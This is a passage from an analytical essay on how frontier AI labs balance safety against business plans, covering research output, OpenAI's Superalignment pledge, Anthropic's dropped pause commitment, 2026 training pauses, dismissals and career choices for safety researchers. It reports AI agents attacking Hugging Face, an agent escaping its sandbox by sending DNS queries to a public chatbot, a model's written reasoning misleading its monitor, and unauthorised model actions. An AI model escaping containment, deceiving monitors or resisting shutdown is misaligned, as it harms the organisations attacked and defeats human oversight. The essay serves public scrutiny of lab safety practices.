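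They blame commercial incentives, since research on such harms could hurt sales or provoke regulation. But the figure for the universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Limited access may be part of the reason, since companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail, and academics who work with a company typically need its approval to publish. The search also left out system cards, where labs report many of their findings.

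A shift in research from bias and copyright towards alignment is roughly what someone worried about loss of control would want, so this result is less discouraging for existential risk than it sounds. Neglecting research on models in real use is still a problem, because models can behave differently outside a test. Persuasion is also relevant to existential risk, since a system that could talk people out of shutting it down would be harder to control.

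The labs' choices also influence what other researchers study. After adjusting for papers with authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers on generative AI had about 78 citations each, and the universities' papers had 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. If labs publish little on a subject, outside researchers have fewer results and methods to build on.

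### How much of a lab's effort goes to safety?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research led by AI used about 12%, though the two categories may overlap because AI can also do safety research.

The percentage is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Gan's starting scenario gave 50% of a lab's total computing to capability research and 5% to safety, so safety received about 9% of research computing. Anthropic's share was a third lower. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% for aligning superintelligence applied to all the computing power it had secured by then, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's share.

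A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a low share of research, because many safety experiments are small, while training a stronger model takes enormous numbers of chips. A team of 50 people who read transcripts and design tests might add very little to a lab's compute use. The estimate also covers a single week, before Anthropic reported its own hacking incidents and moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down together.

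The share also depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and classes six as safety. Another ten go to training a model to admit its mistakes, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell. By reclassifying those ten units, the lab could raise its safety share from 6% to 16% without changing how it uses its compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to adjust or relabel their activities if rules depend on what counts as capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. The definition will matter a great deal if governments cap the capability share, as Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

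Even a precise figure would combine very different kinds of safety work. A lab could spend its whole 6% on filters against abusive images or on finding out whether its models have hidden aims.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. The cover pages state that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal room to fund research that won't earn anything, but doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount.

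Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such improvement. A manager choosing between a safety experiment and one that helps Claude build its successor will know that investors expect the second.

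Anthropic can afford to spend more on safety research. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so another $1 billion for safety would use less than 1% of what remained. But the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more, so chips may be harder to spare than dollars. Staff numbers could partly show how much labs invest in safety, but they also depend on what counts as safety work. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for example, describes a team that works on making models honest and harmless and also on the "ideal persona" for Claude, which is part of what customers pay for.

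### What labs keep to themselves

Labs have some good reasons not to publish safety research. A paper on how a filter detects requests for biological weapons could help somebody get past the filter. Delaney and colleagues think that robustness research is especially likely to stay private for this reason. Other results would help competitors or foreign governments build more capable models. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

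But a company can give the same reasons for hiding something that would embarrass it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

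Someone who fears a race should want Anthropic to keep such information from its rivals. But readers then have to trust the assessors' judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seven weeks earlier, when Anthropic published its figures on computing power, it had said the industry should "do everything possible to minimize the gap" between what labs know and what the public knows (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The assessment shows how hard that is when facts published for the public would also inform competitors.

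The agreement did let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers could therefore learn whether something important was missing. But when a lab decides not to publish one of its own studies, people outside the lab may not know the study exists.

Strauss and colleagues write that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and would hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. That December, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Neither report was mainly about alignment, and neither shows that the company hid evidence of a dangerous model. But six months is still a long wait in this field. Anthropic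 went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months, so a finding could be published after the model it describes is obsolete.

When one lab keeps a known danger secret, other labs can remain exposed to it. Because Anthropic published its finding that Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled one of its monitors, any lab with a similar monitor can check for the same weakness. If Anthropic had kept the finding private, other labs might have discovered the problem only after suffering an attack themselves.

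Such a finding gives a competitor almost no help in building a stronger model, so labs could publish many of them without much risk. Methods that improve both supervision and capability are more difficult cases, and labs should share them selectively, as Guest and colleagues propose.

### Unflattering results that labs did publish

Labs also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on things Claude did without permission in tests and in the company's internal work. It also lists the assessment of the company's hacking incidents, in which Anthropic admitted its own mistakes. Anthropic's August risk report has more than 60 pages on misalignment and lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outside investigators look into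 it.

OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it. Anthropic had more choice about disclosure, because it found its incidents by searching its own records. A company that cared only about its next quarter's sales might not have looked, or might have told only the victims.

Reporting its own failures may also help a lab attract careful customers and the researchers it wants to hire, so a disclosure doesn't prove that the company put safety before profit. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepts that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each of the costly steps he lists in Anthropic's defence. But the critic would have to explain many such steps, and some, such as the strict biological filters, regularly annoy paying customers.

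Interpretability research is harder to explain by incentives alone. In 2024 it did little for a company's reputation among ordinary customers and improved its products only indirectly, yet it was the second most common subject in the published papers. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's particular history and values. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced much the same market and published far less on the subject, so lab leaders do seem to have some freedom to choose which research to pursue.

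They have used that freedom mostly to study and report problems. Publishing evidence against releasing a nearly finished model would test that freedom more, because it would give employees, customers and regulators a reason to object just as the lab was about to start earning back the model's cost.

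## What do labs do when safety conflicts with their plans?

When safety has conflicted with their plans, OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes accepted delays and lost sales, and have sometimes withdrawn or broken promises. According to people who knew its work, OpenAI's main alignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it. Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, and later dropped that commitment. But Anthropic also held back a model with strong hacking abilities, and OpenAI twice paused training on its most advanced models in 2026.

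### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.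 The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

The promise was also hard to check, because OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. Suppose the computing power it had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team might expect 20 units in each of the four years, or only 20 in total, an average of five a year. If the promise meant 20 in total, OpenAI could even provide one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last, so it could give the team almost nothing in the first year and still be on schedule. A fixed amount would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, five units would be 5% of it in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

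Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team did so badly. Five said its problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. On this account, a public promise about controlling superintelligence depended on one executive's influence. Another source said the chip shortage had existed from the start.

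Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said safety work needed to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make much stronger ones safe. This moved effort from a distant danger to problems that affect the next product, though many researchers would defend the choice because experiments on real models have taught them a lot.

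Most research teams want more chips than they get, so refusing a team's request isn't proof of bad faith. But OpenAI had made a public promise to this team, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether it had kept the promise.

OpenAI later closed two other teams with long-term aims. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, and that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the closure of a seven-person team that Altman had announced in September 2024. Both times the staff moved to other teams, so some of their work may have continued, but the disbanded teams no longer had leaders to argue for their budgets.

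### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's policy described levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for it were ready. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out this commitment.

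Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. Finally, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. The think tank RAND had judged that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

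The main argument was about competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) holds that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

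Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the promise's escape clause let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they point out that it did not correct people who believed the promise was binding.

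The new policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. But the policy promises no delay when a careless competitor is close behind. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, this is the situation it is most likely to face.

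The change did not weaken any protection already in use, but it dropped a commitment to a future one. Anthropic had committed to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and it now lists this as a recommendation for the whole industry. In its place, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. Its August report on misalignment, with its higher estimate of the risk, is one of these reports.

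Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, told TIME that the company believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities (summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect it to do nothing for safety that would interfere much with its business.

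Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather have a company admit its limits than keep a promise it won't follow. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they think the change lost a convincing signal. A company that stopped work would have shown that it took the danger seriously, while one that reports an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will alarm people much less.

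The episode also shows how little a voluntary promise can bind a company. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No one outside the company has to agree to the changes. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, its strongest model, to a few organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Its February policy, which had dropped the promise to pause, didn't require this. Williams and Freund had noticed that the new policy no longer mentioned hacking. The previous version had listed it only as an ability under assessment.

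Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue the restriction cost. The company could afford it, since its income in the second quarter, which covered most of the restricted period, was more than $11.5 billion. The restriction may even have helped Anthropic commercially, since competitors had less to copy while its own staff could still use the model.

Even so, this is the clearest example of a lab putting safety before a release. The danger was specific, the company said what was missing, and it did not widely sell a model of this class until it had built the filters.

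### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI began its pauses after it discovered the attack on Hugging Face, which caught its officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Discovered the agents attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down |
| Late July | Began a two-week pause in some training |
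| August 7 | Said it would suspend work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause; some work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Started a new training run |
| September 20 | Another agent got out of its sandbox |
| September 25 | Announced a second pause |
| October 1 | Resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models |
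| October 23 | Announced that it had resumed |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI planned to deploy. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI paused because of the attack and because Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) explains that a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore applied stricter security rules to Astra, so the framework affected what its researchers were allowed to do.

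Liu Xiaojie (2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that Altman said the next models would still arrive soon but the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched. With a fixed number of chips, a lab would have to cut that activity by about 17% to make room for the monitoring.

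OpenAI made these sacrifices when it had strong reasons to hurry. Its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic. However, its research suffered less than the announcement suggests, because staff moved most of the computing power taken from Astra-class models to other models.

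Liu Xiaojie also relays doubts from people online. Some asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had made its systems secure. Others suspected marketing, or thought that labs might start citing safety to explain training runs that were going badly. They offered no evidence, but outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives from real safety concerns.

OpenAI's first round of repairs was not enough to prevent another incident a month after it announced its new protections. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to search for information without internet access. The agent used a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. This was far less harmful than the July attack.

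This time OpenAI said it would stay paused until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). That is a better rule than a fixed two-week pause, because work restarts when the checks succeed. The pause still ended within 11 days of the escape. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training had restarted with internet access barred, but it appeared three weeks after the restart. In early October a newspaper still described the company as paused.

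The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn adds that METR and Redwood Research announced in the same week that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If those flaws already existed on October 1, the checks before the restart had not dealt with all of them. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

Anthropic also slowed down after the summer's incidents, delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety. Even Zarkesh, a critic of the company, praises both decisions. A transfer like this can affect the smaller group more than the larger one. If a lab had 1,000 people on capabilities and 100 on safety, moving 100 capability researchers to safety would double the safety staff and shrink the capability staff by a tenth. The newcomers would need time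 to learn the work, though, and managers could move them back.

No published promise seems to have forced Anthropic to do this. The delays in its February policy apply only to highly capable models, and as late as November Anthropic maintained that its newest model had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. So Anthropic slowed down by choice, in the same year that it argued a pause by one company wouldn't help anyone. The two positions are compatible if the delay is short, because a company loses much less ground in a few weeks than it would by waiting for a level of security that nobody yet knows how to build.

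### Three dismissals and a resignation

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

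The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, answered in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

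OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. If the researchers passed on methods that would help a competitor build a stronger model, a lab worried about a race should object as much as one worried about profits. If they gave METR evidence about a danger, OpenAI punished people for helping an investigation it had invited.

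The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds. Outside investigators learn a lot from employees who speak freely, and employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong will probably say less than they are allowed to. The three researchers wrote that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about their departure had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

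David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned that same week. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough". He wants them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Nobody has reported a connection between his departure and the dismissals.

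Robinson blames the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its protections, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this "guarantees periodic failures". He also argues that the failures grow as systems become more capable. The pauses fit his description fairly well. OpenAI made repairs after an attack, a smaller escape revealed a gap in them, and the company fixed that too. OpenAI could fairly say that the second failure was much milder than the first, but nobody could repair a permanent loss of control afterwards.

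### Why did safety win in some cases and lose in others?

The dismissals are hard to classify because the facts are disputed, and Robinson's essay describes a way of working rather than a single decision. The other cases can be compared more directly.

| Case | Who decided | What the lab had promised | How visible the danger was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% pledge | OpenAI's senior executives | A public figure with no agreed way to count it | Low; it concerned future systems |
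| Promise to pause | Anthropic's leaders and board | A voluntary policy with an escape clause | Uncertain; tests gave ambiguous results |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Nothing specific about hacking | High; the model could already hack well |
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Stricter security for models at the "critical" level | Very high; agents had attacked real organisations |
| Anthropic's delayed run and staff transfer | Anthropic | Apparently nothing that applied | Very high, for the same reason |

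In every case the company made the decision, and how firm its promise sounded is a poor guide to the result. The two most prominent promises failed, and two of the three sacrifices don't appear to have followed from any promise. The exception is OpenAI's security rules for Astra, which set out what staff should do about a model they already had, whereas the 20% pledge and the promise to pause mostly concerned systems that didn't exist yet.

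The visibility of the danger fits the results better. Labs slowed down when a model could already do serious harm, or had just done so, and backed away from costly preparations for harm that was still uncertain. This is worrying for existential risk because a misaligned system capable of taking over might hide its intentions until it was too late to pause. Visible danger also gives a company selfish reasons to be careful. After July, another attack could have brought OpenAI more lawsuits and a harsher investigation in Congress, so we can't infer from its pauses how it would treat a danger that only its own researchers could see.

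Competition influenced these decisions but didn't fully determine them. Anthropic cited its competitors as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause, yet OpenAI paused while it was losing ground to Anthropic. The length of the pauses may explain the difference. OpenAI's two announced pauses total less than four weeks, although its largest run was delayed longer, while a pause under Anthropic's old policy could have lasted until somebody solved a problem that may take years. The Superalignment team also faced pressure besides competition, since most of Kahn's sources thought an internal power struggle had made its position worse.

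Cases like these can't show how often labs choose safety over their plans. Companies announce their sacrifices, while many of the failures become public because employees resign or talk to journalists. Suppose one lab faces 200 conflicts between safety and its plans in a year and chooses safety in 180 of them, while another chooses safety in only 50 of its 200. If each lab announces three sacrifices and two of its failures become public, the public sees the same record for both.

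Employees have sometimes had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources in 2024 asked for anonymity partly because OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the clause, that the company had never used it, and that he would fix it. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

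The smaller decisions are the hardest to learn about. Anthropic's choice to release Mythos 5 without the restraint tasks looked like an ordinary judgement about usability at the time. Outsiders might never have heard of it if the model had not later attacked real systems.

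## Would a safety researcher do more good outside a lab?

A safety researcher with a job offer from an AI lab should consider her counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. It depends on who else would fill the post, how much better she is than that person, and what she would do instead.

### Two job offers

Suppose Ana and Tom each have one offer from a lab and one from a nonprofit. Ana is a very productive experimenter, but the lab has a second candidate who is nearly as good, while the nonprofit can find nobody else. Tom gets less done, but he already understands the lab's monitoring software and the ways a model might fool it. The lab needs someone with that knowledge, and its second candidate would have to learn it. The nonprofit could replace Tom fairly easily.

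| Units of safety work per year | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Own work at the lab | 10 | 6 |
| Second candidate's work at the lab | 9 | 1 |
| Own work at the nonprofit | 5 | 3 |
| Second candidate's work at the nonprofit | 0 | 2 |
| Total if they choose the lab | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Total if they choose the nonprofit | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

Ana would get twice as much done at the lab, but she should choose the nonprofit. Tom should choose the lab, although he would do less there than Ana would.

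If Ana gets the lab job, the second candidate will work somewhere else. If that person would do 3 units of work there, the total with Ana at the lab rises to 13, which is still less than 14. The answer changes if the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, because Ana would then add 10 units at the lab and only 5 at the nonprofit. A post could stay empty at a lab with more safety projects than researchers, as Wen and colleagues describe at Anthropic.

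Some safety work may also do more harm than good. If Tom's monitoring system makes managers confident enough to release a model they should have held back, his 6 units could become −6. Being hard to replace would then make his decision to join worse.

For capability researchers, the same reasoning can favour staying. A commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50%, argued that a worried researcher who quits will probably be replaced by someone almost as good at the work who cares far less about the danger. The commenter would rather have worried people in the lab when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause. But staying helps only if the worried researchers speak up then and don't speed up capability research much more than their replacements would.

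### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who is hopeful about automating alignment research, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and published an essay explaining why. He went to help write the document that describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. He had investigated the risks of advanced AI for almost seven years and thought his background suited this job especially well, so he saw himself as more like Tom than Ana. He also wanted to see how frontier development works in practice after writing about it from a distance.

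Carlsmith raises a serious objection to his own job, which is that most of the existential risk from misalignment may come from models that disobey their instructions. If so, better instructions won't help much, because the hard part is getting a model to obey even an instruction as easy to write as "don't take over the world." Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. He also thinks the document could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

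He thinks Anthropic is more likely to be good for the world than bad, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his decision depends on this, because a safety researcher can do good inside a company that does harm overall. This is right up to a point, since Anthropic will exist whether or not he joins. But if employing respected safety researchers helps a company recruit, reassure officials or release its models, those researchers are partly responsible for some of the harm it does.

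Carlsmith strongly supports what he calls capability restraint, meaning ways to slow or stop frontier development, ideally everywhere at once. Some people think this work is best done outside the companies it would restrict. He answers that researchers have to use the time gained by slowing down to learn how to make AI safe, and that people inside a lab can promote restraint too, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

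In the essay, he puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster. He writes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

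Much of Carlsmith's doubt about joining Anthropic concerns whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and other organisations may need them more. He admits he is adding to this problem. His choice could also lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, which is one reason he publicly explained the limits of his endorsement.

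### Rogero's case against

Joe Rogero argued in June 2025 that when a software engineer asks whether to work at a frontier lab, the answer should always be "no". These labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and in his view none is on track to solve the hard parts of alignment. A researcher may refuse to do capability work, but Rogero thinks most safety work at labs either makes further scaling possible or serves as an excuse for it.

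He accepts that labs have done landmark alignment research and a large share of the world's interpretability research. But he doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much, and points out that a confidentiality agreement might stop that person from taking an important insight elsewhere. He also rejects joining a lab to gain experience, because competition for these jobs is so intense that anyone who can get one is probably good enough to do useful research somewhere else. If he is right, most people with an offer from a lab have a good alternative, and Ana's situation is more common than Tom's.

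Rogero thinks a newcomer who wanted to change a lab from within would have to reach a position of influence without adopting the company's outlook, get the whole organisation to act against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He believes people have already tried this and failed because of the incentives. The events of 2026 only partly support him. Anthropic did slow down, but only after its models had attacked real organisations, and we don't know how much ordinary employees influenced the decision.

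He also answers the argument about replacements, saying he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job. He recommends that worried engineers go into policy and technical governance, where he thinks the need is most urgent, or join outside research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

Carlsmith and Rogero disagree more about how much the work is worth than about who would replace whom. Rogero could accept every number in the table's nonprofit rows and still reject the 10 and the 6, because he thinks a lab's safety work rarely addresses the problems that would decide whether humanity survives. Anthropic's restraint tasks suggest that such work can make current models behave better, but they can't show whether it would help with a superintelligence. "Always" is therefore too strong, though Rogero's argument should worry anyone whose project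 mainly improves the next product.

### Staying in order to sound the alarm

Some people stay at a lab so that they can warn the world if they see something terrible. This could matter more as labs keep more of their strongest models to themselves. Rogero is sympathetic, but has three doubts:

1. Access depends on seniority. Labs fear leaks, so they are likely to reserve the most important information for senior staff, and a newcomer is unlikely to see more than worried employees who already work there.
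2. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance. Even if the law prevents the company from firing them, managers can keep them away from sensitive work afterwards.
3. The alarm needs clear evidence. There may never be one obvious moment of danger, and what alarms a researcher may mean little to a politician.

The second and third doubts make each other worse. Suppose an employee who speaks out now has a 10% chance of convincing people and a 90% chance of being early enough for it to help. That gives a 9% chance of success. In a year the evidence is stronger but there is less time to act, so the chances are 30% and 60%, which gives 18%. In two years they are 40% and 20%, which gives 8%. In this example the employee should speak out after a year, but nobody has these numbers when deciding, and it will always be tempting to wait for better evidence.

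An employee can warn people without revealing secrets, although contracts may discourage even that. In a statement posted on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the US. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. This protects criticism but does not allow anyone to disclose confidential material, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows that the boundary between the two can be disputed.

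### Pay, colleagues and identity

A researcher who joins a lab planning to leave at the right moment has to trust their own future judgement. Carlsmith worries that a company can be an echo chamber, and that a high salary or shares in the company can make people reluctant to harm its business. He planned to live so that he could leave comfortably even if Anthropic's shares and the rest of the AI industry lost their value. He also arranged to write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself, with Anthropic approving only what he wrote about his work there. If he couldn't write publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

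These precautions help most with pressures a person can see. It is harder to plan for a gradual change in whom you trust, like the one Zarkesh noticed in himself only after leaving Anthropic. Carlsmith had published many of his views before joining, so outsiders can at least compare them with what he writes later. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues', because he might learn something true from them.

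Owning shares in a lab can also make an employee's warning more convincing, since people tend to believe someone who speaks against their own financial interest. An employee who says publicly that the company is dangerous may lose a lot of money. But most listeners won't know what the speaker owns, and may assume that anyone a lab pays is defending it, or promoting its technology by making it sound powerful.

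People outside labs have incentives that can bias them too, though these may be weaker than a lab's because less money is involved. A critic can win donors and admirers by sounding alarmed, and someone who gave up a very large salary has a reason to keep believing that the sacrifice was right.

### What resignations achieved in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose warning Anthropic's Evan Hubinger endorsed, announced his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also urged other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

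He was not a safety researcher. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, as Solender and Curi report. A large company can replace one such researcher fairly quickly, so anything important he achieved came from what he said rather than the work he stopped doing. By the next day, his announcement had more than 115 million views.

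Some of what followed, such as Hubinger's reply, was clearly a response to Coxon. Other people had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan notes that this time people still working at Anthropic agreed in public. Their agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. It is also an argument for staying, because Hubinger could confirm the warning as a current employee only because he hadn't left.

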